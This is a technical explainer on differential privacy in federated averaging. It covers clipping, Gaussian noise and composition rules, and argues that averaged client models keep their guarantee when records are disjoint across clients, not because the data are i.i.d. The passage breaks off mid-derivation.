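# Differential privacy of averaged client models in federated learning, and the role of the i.i.d. assumption

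## What federated averaging and differential privacy are

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many participants, called clients, without moving the data. Clients may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg).

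Keeping the raw data at the client does not make the process private, because a model's parameters depend on its training data. McMahan and colleagues give the extreme example of a text model with one input per vocabulary word, where the non-zero entries of a client's gradient can show exactly which words the user typed. RTAU's *protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a UK government blog post, says that trained models can also reveal training data, including whole images and snippets of text.

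Differential privacy is the usual formal guarantee of privacy. It limits how much the output of a computation can change when one unit of the input data changes, and designers normally meet this limit by adding random noise. If clients add noise as they train, each client model has a numerical guarantee. The server then averages the models, which leaves the question of what guarantee the average has.

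### One round of federated averaging

The server holds the current global model, which is a long list of numbers θ (the model's parameters). One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends each of them θ.
2. Client $i$ starts from θ and trains on its own $n_i$ records by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of records, computes the direction in which the model's error on that batch falls fastest (the gradient), moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats for one or more passes through its data. The result is the client model $\theta_i$.
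3. Client $i$ sends $\theta_i$ to the server. Some systems send the update $\theta_i - \theta$ instead, which carries the same information, since the server already has θ.
4. The server replaces the global model with the weighted average

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_i, \qquad n = \sum_i n_i,$$

where the sums run over the clients taking part. The next round starts from $\theta_{\text{new}}$.

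The weight $n_i/n$ is client $i$'s share of the records, so the model from a hospital with a fifth of the records has a weight of 1/5 in the average. With 100 hospitals that have the same number of records, every weight is 1/100.

Clients are weighted by their number of records so that, if each takes a single gradient step on all its data, the average is exactly the model that one gradient step on the pooled data would have produced. This equality breaks when clients take many steps before they report, but they then need to communicate less often. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with gradient descent that synchronises after every step. The common starting point in step 1 also matters. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad, but averaging two models with the same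 start produced a model better than either.

### What differential privacy limits

Averaging over many people does not guarantee each person's privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the standard counterexample. Suppose someone asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both answers are aggregates over a large group, but the difference between them reveals whether X has the trait.

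Differential privacy rules this out by comparing what an algorithm does on two datasets that are almost the same. A randomised algorithm $M$ (a "mechanism") is (ε, δ)-differentially private, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If both are 0, the output has the same distribution on both datasets, so it reveals nothing about how they differ. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely on one dataset as on the other. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the ratio set by ε. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, say it should be less than one divided by the number of records.

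The definition of differential privacy holds the datasets fixed and takes probabilities only over the mechanism's random choices, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019) explain in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The inequality does not involve any distribution from which the data came.

Papers define "neighbouring" datasets differently. Abadi and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours if one has a single record that the other lacks (add-or-remove). Dong and colleagues treat them as neighbours if they have the same size and differ in the content of one record (replace-one). *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) allows adding, removing and replacing. The definition affects how much noise is needed. In a sum of vectors, each of length at most $C$, removing one vector moves the sum by at most $C$, but replacing one can move it by $2C$ if the old and new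 vectors point in opposite directions. Hiding a replacement therefore takes twice as much noise for the same guarantee. Replace-one is convenient in federated averaging because it leaves every $n_i$ unchanged, so the weights $n_i/n$ can be public. Under add-or-remove, the count must also stay hidden.

### Clipping, noise and DP-SGD

Dwork and Roth stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm, and many algorithms can meet it. In federated learning, nearly all of them bound how much one unit of data can affect a computed quantity and add noise in proportion to that bound. The bound is the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance the quantity can move between neighbouring datasets.

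A neural network's gradient has no natural bound, so the algorithm has to impose one. Clipping does this. If the gradient vector $g$ is longer than a threshold $C$, the algorithm shrinks it to length $C$, and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$g \;\leftarrow\; g \,/\, \max\!\left(1, \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{C}\right).$$

At every training step, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, draws a random group of records and computes the gradient for each record separately. It clips each gradient to length at most $C$, adds them up, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the group size and takes a step. A separate procedure, the privacy accountant, tracks the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues added the noise during training because they had no tight bound on how much the final parameters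 depend on one record, and adding enough noise to the final parameters to cover the worst case would have ruined the model.

The same method also works at the level of whole clients. A client can train without noise, and the algorithm then clips its whole update to a fixed maximum length and adds noise to the sum or average of the clipped updates. This algorithm is DP-FedAvg, from *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017). Because clipping bounds the client's entire contribution, the privacy guarantee covers all of the client's data.

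Three rules do most of the work once a mechanism has its guarantee:

- **Post-processing:** any computation on a private output that does not touch the data again keeps the guarantee.
- **Sequential composition:** when several mechanisms use the same data, their privacy losses accumulate, and in the simplest version $k$ mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-DP are together $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$-DP.
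- **Parallel composition:** when mechanisms run on disjoint parts of the data, together they cost only the largest of their individual losses.

### Gaussian differential privacy as a calculating tool

Adding up the ε's of successive computations gives a valid but loose bound on the total privacy loss. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the definition of differential privacy, because a single pair (ε, δ) cannot describe exactly what a sequence of private computations reveals. Their alternative definition considers an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether the dataset was $D$ or $D'$. The attacker can make two mistakes, a false alarm or a miss, and reducing the chance of one increases the chance of the other. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if this decision is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with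 variance 1 has mean 0 or mean μ.

This makes μ fairly easy to interpret. At μ = 1, an attacker who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the record's presence at most 26% of the time, compared with 5% for blind guessing. An attacker who keeps the two error rates equal can get them no lower than 31%. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private, since both error rates can then fall to 7%. At μ = 6, the guarantee provides almost no protection.

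The arithmetic is simple:

- Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ/μ on a quantity of sensitivity Δ gives μ-GDP.
- Mechanisms with parameters $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ on the same data are together $\sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \cdots + \mu_k^2}$-GDP. Two 1-GDP releases give about 1.41, where plain addition would give 2.
- On disjoint data the parameter is the maximum of the $\mu_i$, as Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021), in *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*, proved.
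- A μ-GDP guarantee for one record is a $k\mu$-GDP guarantee for any $k$ records together.

A single DP-SGD step on all of a client's data is a Gaussian mechanism. Its sum of clipped gradients has sensitivity $C$ under add-or-remove and its noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so the step is $1/\sigma$-GDP. When records are sampled at random, GDP no longer describes the step exactly, but Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem showing that long sequences of private steps approach GDP.

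Most papers and software still quote (ε, δ), so the conversion matters. The two notions translate exactly: μ-GDP is the same thing as (ε, δ(ε))-DP at every ε ≥ 0 at once, with

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi(a) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(a - \mu), \qquad a = \frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. One μ thus stands for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. For μ = 1, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.13 at ε = 1, δ ≈ 0.0015 at ε = 3, and δ = 10⁻⁵ at ε ≈ 4.4. The usual way to quote 1-GDP is therefore "about (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-DP". Since $e^{4.4}$ is roughly 80, that looks alarming, and the attacker's error rates are the better guide to what it means.

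### Private in what unit, against whom, seeing what

The statement "the model is differentially private" has no definite meaning until we specify the unit the guarantee protects, the observer it protects against, and what that observer sees.

The unit of protection can be one record, one client's whole dataset, or all of one person's data across clients. When clients are phones, client-level protection makes sense, since a phone's data are more or less one person's data. Researchers disagree about which unit suits institutions such as hospitals and schools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, argue that the patients and students need protecting but the institutions do not, and that the law may even require an institution to disclose that it takes part. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*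 (2026), on banking and healthcare, instead uses the entire institution as the unit. Protecting the institution is the stronger guarantee because it also covers each record, but with few clients the noise it needs greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

A strong privacy guarantee for each record can be a weak one for the whole client. Suppose a client's model is 1-GDP for each record. By the rule for groups, it is $k$-GDP for $k$ records together, so a client with only six records is already at μ = 6, where Dong and colleagues find almost no privacy left. A record-level guarantee therefore implies very little protection for the client as a whole. It protects a person at the stated level only if that person has one record. Liu and colleagues assume this, using the example of students who each attend exactly one school, but patients can have several records.

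The observer can be the server, the other clients, or anyone who later obtains the final model. In *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025) add a network eavesdropper and clients who collude with the server. Xu et al. assume that all of these observers are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol and only inspect the data visible to them.

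In plain FedAvg, the server receives every client model (the joint view), while the other clients and the eventual users see only the averages that the server sends out (the average-only view). *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, separating the privacy of the models that clients upload from the privacy of the global model they get back. A view also includes what an observer saw in earlier rounds. In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) state their guarantee for a client's full transcript, meaning all the messages it sends over all rounds, because a server can keep old messages and analyze them together.

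*Federated f-Differential Privacy* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a complete specification. Its motivating case is a group of hospitals in different countries that train a COVID-19 model together, where a hospital's participation is not secret but each patient's record is. The definition therefore protects one record at one client from other clients, which see the models the server returns to them. In the weak version a single other client attacks alone, and in the strong version all the other clients pool the models they have received. The function $f$ describes the trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses in general form, with μ-GDP as a special case. Neither version treats the server as an observer, although the training algorithm does not need a trusted server, since clients add noise before sending anything.

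The established labels are a poor substitute for this kind of specification because their meanings vary. "Local differential privacy" traditionally means that each person randomises their own data before sharing it, but Lowy and Razaviyayn use it for a hospital that holds its patients' true records and randomises only the messages it sends. *Differential Privacy*, from the documentation of the federated-learning software Flower, uses the same name for two client-side methods, DP-SGD during training and noise on the finished update, and warns that they protect at different levels.

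### Who adds the noise

Much of the confusion about averaged models goes away once it is clear where the noise enters. Three arrangements are common.

| Who adds the noise | What the server receives | Observers the guarantee covers | Guarantee of a single client's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, before sending | Every client model, already noisy | Server, other clients, users of the final model | Its own: record-level with DP-SGD, client-level if the client clips and noises its whole update |
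| A trusted server, on the combined update | Every client update, without noise | Other clients, users of the final model | None |
| Each client adds a share, under secure aggregation | Only the noisy sum | Server, other clients, users of the final model | Weak on its own; the intended guarantee belongs to the sum |

*Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) and the original DP-FedAvg both use a trusted server. This arrangement needs relatively little noise, but the server receives the clients' updates without noise. Lowy and Razaviyayn object that a model can satisfy the definition of differential privacy while an untrustworthy server reads everything the clients send. The client models here have no privacy guarantee for averaging to preserve, because the guarantee begins only when the server adds noise.

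Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the client updates without learning any individual update. It does not limit what the sum reveals, so designers combine it with noise. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, each of $r$ participating clients clips its update and adds noise with $1/r$ of the variance that the sum requires, so the combined noise has the full variance. Each client's noise is too small to protect its update well on its own, so the method relies on secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server.

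Of these arrangements, only adding noise at the client gives every client model a full guarantee of its own. We can then ask whether averaging preserves that guarantee. In the example of 100 equal-sized hospitals, each hospital computes an update and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ, the largest distance that replacing one of its records could move the update. Each update is then 1-GDP for each of that hospital's records, or about (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-DP. The server, which can read all 100 noisy updates, publishes their average, with a weight of 1/100 on each.

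Bhaskar, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* that the average is still 1-GDP for every record at every hospital because the clients' datasets are i.i.d., meaning that all records at all clients are independent draws from one common distribution. If the guarantee depends on that assumption, it is poorly supported in most real deployments, because McMahan and colleagues count non-i.i.d. data among the defining characteristics of federated learning.

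## Working out the guarantee for one round of averaging

Bhaskar and colleagues are right that the average of the 100 hospital updates is 1-GDP for every record at every hospital, but the result does not need i.i.d. data. It follows from four conditions:

- Each record sits at exactly one client. (People whose data several clients hold need a separate calculation.)
- The clients draw their noise independently of one another.
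- Neighbouring datasets differ in one record at one client, and no record moves to a different client.
- The averaging weights are the same for both neighbouring datasets.

### Why the average keeps the clients' guarantee

Suppose the server publishes the whole list of 100 noisy updates as well as their average. Write $p_i(u_i \mid D_i)$ for the probability density with which hospital $i$, holding data $D_i$, sends the update $u_i$. The hospitals draw their noise independently, so the density of the whole list is the product of the 100 individual densities. Now replace one record at hospital 7, which turns $D_7$ into $D_7'$ and leaves the other 99 datasets as they were. The ratio that differential privacy limits is

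$$\frac{\prod_i p_i(u_i \mid D_i)}{\prod_i p_i(u_i \mid D_i')} = \frac{p_7(u_7 \mid D_7)}{p_7(u_7 \mid D_7')}.$$

The other 99 factors are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel, leaving only hospital 7's ratio, which its own guarantee limits. An attacker who also sees the other 99 updates can therefore detect the change no better than one who sees only hospital 7's.

This is the parallel composition theorem, which *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) traces to Frank McSherry. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) uses the cancellation to prove the theorem for add-or-remove neighbours in SampCert, a library for the proof checker Lean.

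A guarantee with a non-zero δ needs one more line. Let $O$ be any set of lists. Fix the updates $z$ from the other 99 hospitals, and let $O_z$ be the set of updates from hospital 7 that would complete the list to one in $O$. Hospital 7's inequality holds for $O_z$ whatever $z$ is, so it also holds on average over $z$:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] = \mathbb{E}_z \Pr[M_7(D_7) \in O_z] \le \mathbb{E}_z\big[e^{\varepsilon_7}\Pr[M_7(D_7') \in O_z] + \delta_7\big] = e^{\varepsilon_7}\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta_7.$$

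The last equality holds because nothing changes at the other 99 hospitals, so $z$ has the same distribution under $D$ and $D'$. The bound includes δ only once, rather than once for each of the 100 hospitals.

The privacy guarantee for the list also holds for the average. Let $S$ be any set of possible averages, and let $T$ be the set of all lists whose average lies in $S$. The average falls in $S$ exactly when the list falls in $T$, so every inequality that holds for the list holds for the average too. This is the post-processing rule, which *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) gives for any randomised function of a private output. The server may therefore also round the average, compress it, leave out some updates at random or add noise of its own. Fine-tuning the average on records from one of the hospitals would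 use private data again, so that step needs its own privacy budget.

This proof does not depend on how the data are distributed. It would still hold if one hospital treated only children and another only people over 80. It does require the hospitals' datasets to be disjoint, meaning that no record is held by more than one hospital. Drawing patients from the same population does not ensure this, because two such hospitals can still have patients in common, which would affect the guarantee.

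The proof also needs independent noise, which is easy to confuse with independent data. *On Convergence of Federated Averaging Langevin Dynamics* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of federated averaging in which clients share part of their noise, giving it a correlation ρ between clients. The shared part speeds up convergence slightly, but an observer with two client models can subtract one from the other and largely cancel it. In the paper's privacy bound, the privacy loss per local step is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At ρ = 0.9 it is 2.3 times its value for independent noise, and at ρ = 1 there is no guarantee. Starting every client's random number generator from the same seed causes the same problem.

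The argument holds for any number of hospitals and any weights, so the average of 10,000 updates, each 1-GDP, gets the same bound as the average of two. The other hospitals' noise may provide further protection against an observer who sees only the average, but showing this requires a different proof.

### Clients with different privacy budgets

The cancellation leaves only the factor of the client whose record changed, so the guarantee for each record has its own client's ε. Suppose hospitals A, B and C send updates with ε = 1, 2 and 8, all with δ = 0, and the server averages them. Changing a record at A can multiply the probability of any published result by at most $e^1 \approx 2.7$. At B the limit is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and at C it is $e^8$, or about 3,000.

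A guarantee for an arbitrary record has to cover the worst case, so the average is 8-DP. The three budgets would add up to 11 only if all three hospitals had trained on the same records. The mean of the budgets, about 3.7, is not a valid guarantee because it understates the possible privacy loss for patients at C.

Patients at A keep ε = 1 whatever C does. If C sent its update with no noise, the overall maximum would be infinite, but the ratio for a record at A would still be at most e ≈ 2.7. A single figure for the whole system can therefore be correct but uninformative for most patients. A paper with unequal budgets should list each client's ε, and any single figure it quotes should be the largest.

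The same rule holds when the hospitals train one after another, each starting from the previous hospital's noisy model, because the theorem of Smith and colleagues also applies when each mechanism uses the outputs of the earlier ones.

For (ε, δ)-DP, *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2022) proves that the combined guarantee is the largest ε together with the largest δ. This is safe but can be loose. If one client has (1, 10⁻³) and another has (4, 10⁻⁶), the combined pair is (4, 10⁻³), which is weaker than either client's own guarantee. Listing the pairs separately avoids this loss.

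Smith and colleagues prove the same rule for f-differential privacy, where each client's guarantee is a curve of the attacker's miss rate against the false-alarm rate. A client whose data did not change has the curve for two identical distributions, and combining that curve with any other leaves the other unchanged. The guarantee for a record at client $i$ is therefore that client's own curve, $f_i$.

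A single curve that covers everybody must lie on or below every $f_i$. If the curves cross, their pointwise minimum may not be convex, which the definition requires, so Smith and colleagues use the highest convex curve that lies on or below them all. Gaussian curves do not cross, because a larger μ gives a lower curve everywhere, so the curve with the largest μ covers everybody. If 99 hospitals have μ = 1 and one has μ = 3, the average is 3-GDP overall, but records at the 99 hospitals still have a 1-GDP guarantee.

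### Replacements that move a record to another client

With replace-one neighbours, the proof works as before if the replacement happens within one hospital's dataset. But a definition that compares *pooled* datasets of equal size also allows one hospital to lose a record while another gains a different one. Two hospitals' datasets then change, so two factors fail to cancel and the maximum rule no longer holds.

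Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give a counterexample in which every client publishes its exact number of records. Under replace-one, a dataset's size never changes, so each client's release on its own is 0-DP, the strongest guarantee possible. But if a hospital with 500 records loses one and a hospital with 300 gains one, the published counts change from (500, 300) to (499, 301) with certainty. The probability of publishing (500, 300) drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows, although the maximum rule gives ε = 0. The case is realistic, since in plain FedAvg the server needs exactly these counts to compute its weights.

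Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also prove a corrected bound. Each client's mechanism must keep its guarantee even when a replacement makes that client's dataset one record larger or smaller, which publishing the exact count does not. If this holds, the combined ε is the largest sum $\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_j$ over two different clients. For hospitals with ε = 1, 2 and 8, the costs are:

| What the replacement does | ε |
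|---|---|
| Changes a record inside A, B or C | 1, 2 or 8 |
| Moves a record between A and B | 3 |
| Moves a record between A and C | 9 |
| Moves a record between B and C | 10 |

The overall guarantee is therefore 10-DP instead of 8-DP, but this is still better than the 11-DP from sequential composition. For a move between two 1-GDP hospitals, the guarantee is about 1.41-GDP, the same as for two 1-GDP releases of the same data.

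If the budgets 1, 2 and 8 refer to add-or-remove neighbours, a move counts as one removal and one addition, which gives the same sums. But a replacement inside C is a removal and an addition that both affect C, so its privacy loss can be up to 16.

Replacing a record inside a fixed client is safe because the record's contents do not determine which client holds it. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues illustrate this with a database whose rows have permanent numbers. If the row number alone determines which part a row belongs to, changing the row's contents affects only that part, and the maximum rule holds. Digalakis (2023), in *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy*, makes the same distinction for data held by several mutually distrustful parties. Parallel composition fails if a record can leave one party's dataset while another joins a second party's, but it holds if neighbouring datasets are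 defined separately for each party.

Federated learning usually fits the safe case, since a patient's record is at the hospital that treated them. But the guarantee then hides only what the record says, not which hospital holds it, which could matter a lot if one of the clients is an addiction clinic.

In a paper, the definition of neighbouring datasets is what to check. *FedFDP* (Ling, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines neighbours as two versions of a single client's dataset, $D_i$ and $D_i'$, as the maximum rule requires. Deng and colleagues require only that the two datasets have the same size and differ in one data point. Their bound treats the clients' weights as constants, so it makes sense only if the replacement stays inside one client. In code, the guarantee depends on how the program assigns records to clients. The maximum rule applies if the program assigns them by hospital or by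 row number. If the assignment depends on a postcode, a diagnosis or any other field that a replacement could change, records can move between clients, and the guarantee is the largest pairwise sum.

### Weights that depend on record counts

Under add-or-remove neighbours, adding a record to one hospital changes the total $n$ and therefore every FedAvg weight $n_i/n$. The server then uses a different function for each of the two neighbouring datasets, so post-processing no longer applies.

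The effect on the average is usually small. Suppose that the client models stay as they are, that their weighted average is $a$, and that hospital $j$ gains a record. The new average is

$$a + \frac{\theta_j - a}{n+1}.$$

With 100 hospitals of 1,000 records each, the shift is about 1/100,000 of the distance between hospital $j$'s model and the average. The noise may well hide this from an observer who sees only the average, but the proof above does not show that it does. Noise does not protect the weights from an observer who also has the client models, because the average is an exact function of the models and the weights, so the observer can solve for the weights. In plain FedAvg, the server already knows the counts. An exact count has no finite ε under add-or-remove, so the guarantee does not cover a server that knows it, however much noise the models carry.

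There are several ways to fix this:

- **Treat the counts as public.** Replace-one neighbours inside a fixed client allow this, and it is the simplest choice when hospitals publish their patient numbers anyway.
- **Use weights that ignore the data.** *ULDP-FL* (2023), a method for organisations that may hold data on the same people, starts with equal weights because they cause no privacy violation. The cost is bias. With equal weights, a record at a clinic with 100 records has ten times the influence of a record at a hospital with 1,000.
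- **Add noise to the counts.** Under add-or-remove, a count has sensitivity 1, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 makes it 0.1-GDP. If the model update is 1-GDP, the two together are $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$-GDP. A count of 1,000 is then typically off by about 1%, and the hospital pays only once if the server keeps using the same noisy count.

Noisy counts are so cheap that there is little excuse for leaving the counts out of the accounting.

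If the weights go back to the clients, the counts need protection from the other clients as well as from the server. *ULDP-FL* uses a finer count, the number of records each person has at each organisation. If the server collected these counts, it would see them directly, and the organisations could estimate one another's counts from the weights it sent back. The method therefore includes a protocol that protects the counts from both the server and the other organisations.

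The warning sign in a paper is an add-or-remove definition combined with weights of $n_i/n$ and no explanation of how the server learns $n_i$. In code, it is a client function that returns the number of training examples along with the model.

The noise also has to match the definition of neighbouring datasets. Ling and colleagues use raw record counts as weights, which their replace-one definition allows. But their formula for the model's privacy loss assumes that one record can move the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$, which is the bound for adding or removing a record. Replacing a record can move the sum by up to $2C$, so the stated ε is too small for the noise they add. Under an add-or-remove definition, the noise would match the stated ε, but the counts would be unprotected.

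### Weights and client selection that depend on other data

Many aggregation methods give more weight to clients whose models perform well or agree with the others, often to cope with non-i.i.d. data. If the server could still compute the weights after every client had sent its noisy model and deleted its data, the weighting is post-processing and uses no additional privacy budget. This covers weights based on the distances between noisy models or on their accuracy on a public test set. Weights based on a model's loss or accuracy on the client's own records require further releases of private data, and each release needs its own privacy budget.

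*AdeptHEQ-FL* (2025) makes such a score differentially private by adding noise. Each client measures its model's accuracy on $m_i$ validation records. One validation record can change the accuracy by at most $1/m_i$, so the client adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/(m_i\varepsilon)$, using ε = 1 in each round. With 200 validation records, the scale is 0.005, or half a percentage point. The server then turns the noisy accuracies into weights, which is post-processing.

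The figure $1/m_i$ is correct for a validation record when the model is fixed, but a *training* record can affect the score through the model, and it could change the model's answers on many validation records. The client should therefore score the noisy model that it sends, not a noise-free copy. If it does, and if it keeps its training and validation records separate, each record counts against only one privacy budget, the model's or the score's. If it uses the same records for both, the two budgets add up. The total that *AdeptHEQ-FL* gives for 20 rounds, (10, 10⁻⁵), looks too low. At ε = 1 per round, simple addition gives ε = 20, and the advanced composition formula gives even more.

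Ling and colleagues account for the privacy loss more completely. In *FedFDP*, the clients report their losses so that the server can compute a global loss, which the clients use to make the model perform more evenly across clients. Each client clips the loss of each record, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and divides by the batch size. The clipping threshold is the previous round's noisy mean, so choosing it adds no privacy loss. Ling and colleagues calculate the privacy loss of the model and of the reported loss separately, using Rényi differential privacy (a measure of privacy loss that adds up over successive releases), and add the two before converting to (ε, δ).

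Even with the extra privacy loss, *FedFDP* reached 54.2% accuracy on the image-classification benchmark CIFAR-10 with a stated total of ε = 3.52, compared with 52.6% for differentially private FedAvg. The concern about the $2C$ shift applies to the stated ε of both methods.

*Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what can go wrong. A trusted server adds the noise, and the guarantee is meant to protect an institution's whole update. The server clips the updates to length $C$ and gives more weight to those close to the mean. Khan and colleagues argue that the weighting does not undermine the guarantee because the server computes the weights after clipping. But clipping only limits the size of an update, and the weights still depend on updates that carry no noise.

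This affects how much noise the server has to add. To estimate the sensitivity, the server replaces one update with an artificial one and measures how far the average moves, while keeping the old weights. With a real neighbouring dataset, the changed update would shift the mean, which would change every institution's distance from the mean and therefore every weight. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not a formal bound and give $4C$ as a conservative one.

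With six institutions per round and fixed equal weights, replacing one update could move the average by at most $2C/6 = C/3$. A provable guarantee with similarity weights thus needs 12 times as much noise. The stated ε is correct only if the estimated sensitivity is at least as large as the true sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were four times the estimate, the true ε would be roughly four times the stated one.

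The same test applies to client selection. If the server picks the clients with the highest loss, a client's presence in the round reveals something about its data, even if its update is private. Khan and colleagues avoid this by randomly shuffling the list of institutions and taking six at a time, which uses no client data. A selection rule based on noisy scores is also fine as long as the privacy budget accounts for the scores.

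Reviewers can trace in the code every number the client sends besides the model, such as losses, accuracies and other training metrics, and check whether it passes through a noise step. They can also check what the privacy accountant counts. If its only input is the noise from DP-SGD, the reported ε covers only the model.

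## Checking whether the same person's data sit at several clients

The guarantee for one round requires each record to be held by exactly one client. Bhaskar and colleagues instead assume that client data are i.i.d., and conclude that the global model is "at least as private as any of its ingredient client models".

This conclusion is correct if no two clients share a record and all clients use the same ε. In the paper's experiments, all clients use the same ε, but they share so many records that the conclusion is false for the server, which is the observer Bhaskar and colleagues set out to defend against.

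### Why the condition is disjoint data

Bhaskar and colleagues support the claim with Theorem 1 of Smith and colleagues, sequential composition, which for 100 clients gives a privacy loss 100 times that of one client. They need the next theorem, parallel composition. They quote it with the right number earlier in the paper, so the citation is probably a slip. Neither theorem has a condition on the distribution of the data.

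Smith and colleagues state parallel composition for mechanisms that each see only the records in their own disjoint part of the data *domain*, the set of all possible records. Taken literally, i.i.d. clients do not meet this condition. If 100 hospitals draw patients from the same distribution, a record with any given contents could turn up at any of them, so no hospital has a part of the domain to itself. Two hospitals would meet the condition if one admitted only children and the other only adults, but their data would then be as far from i.i.d. as possible.

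The usual fix is to label each record with the number of the database it came from. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022), in *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, add this label as a column, merge the databases, and split the result by that column. The parts are then disjoint whatever the records contain, so the theorem applies to both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. clients. But if hospitals 3 and 8 both hold the same patient's record, the merged table has two rows for that patient, and a guarantee for one row protects only one of them.

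The i.i.d. assumption does not rule out shared records, because real clients draw from a finite pool, such as the residents of a city or the training set of a benchmark, where independent draws often coincide. Independent draws from a continuous distribution coincide with probability zero, but this does not depend on clients having the same distribution. For example, 100 hospitals that draw independently from 100 different continuous distributions would not share a record either.

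The table gives the guarantee for one record when every client model is μ-GDP and the observer sees all of them. Here $m$ is the number of clients that hold the record.

| | Each record at one client | Some record at $m$ clients |
|---|---|---|
| **i.i.d. clients** | μ (one shuffled dataset, dealt out in equal shares) | √m·μ (each client draws its own random sample from one dataset) |
| **Non-i.i.d. clients** | μ (a children's hospital and a hospital for people over 80) | √m·μ (a cancer centre and a general hospital with patients in common) |

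Only the overlap changes the guarantee.

### Overlap in the experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues

Bhaskar and colleagues give each client a random 10% of the training set, which is 6,000 of 60,000 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 of 50,000 for CIFAR-10. They run the experiment with 10, 25, 50 and 100 clients.

Ten clients could divide the 60,000 images among themselves without sharing any. Twenty-five clients hold 150,000 images in total, so at least one image must be at three or more clients. With 100 clients the total is 600,000, and an image is at ten clients on average.

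Even with ten clients, if they draw their samples independently, about 26% of the images end up at two or more clients and 35% at none. With 100 clients, the number of copies per image varies around ten, and the most-copied image is typically at about 25 clients. This overlap comes from the independent draws, and clients could avoid it only by coordinating so that no client picks an image that another has already taken.

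In one round of the running example, 100 clients each add Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ to their update, which makes each update 1-GDP. Suppose $m$ clients hold the same record. In the likelihood ratio between this round and one in which all $m$ copies are changed, the factors of the other $100 - m$ clients still cancel, but $m$ factors remain.

Each of the $m$ updates shifts by at most Δ. Put end to end, they form one long vector that shifts by at most $\sqrt{m}\,\Delta$, while the noise in every direction still has standard deviation Δ. The joint view is therefore $\sqrt{m}$-GDP. If the clients have different guarantees $\mu_i$, and $S$ is the set of clients that hold the record, the general formula is

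$$\mu_{\text{joint}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} \mu_i^2}, \qquad \text{or } \sqrt{m}\,\mu \text{ if all } \mu_i = \mu.$$

This is the ordinary rule for several GDP releases of the same data, so it also holds for clients that use DP-SGD. For ten copies, μ is √10 ≈ 3.2 instead of 1. An attacker with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the record up to 94% of the time, compared with 26% at μ = 1. In (ε, δ) terms, the guarantee weakens from about (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-DP to about (18, 10⁻⁵)-DP. For an image with 25 copies, μ is 5.

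Someone who sees only the average is in a different position. The average of $k$ updates, each with noise of standard deviation Δ/μ, has noise of standard deviation $\Delta/(\mu\sqrt{k})$. The $m$ copies can each move the average by Δ/k, so together they move it by at most $m\Delta/k$. Dividing the largest shift by the noise gives

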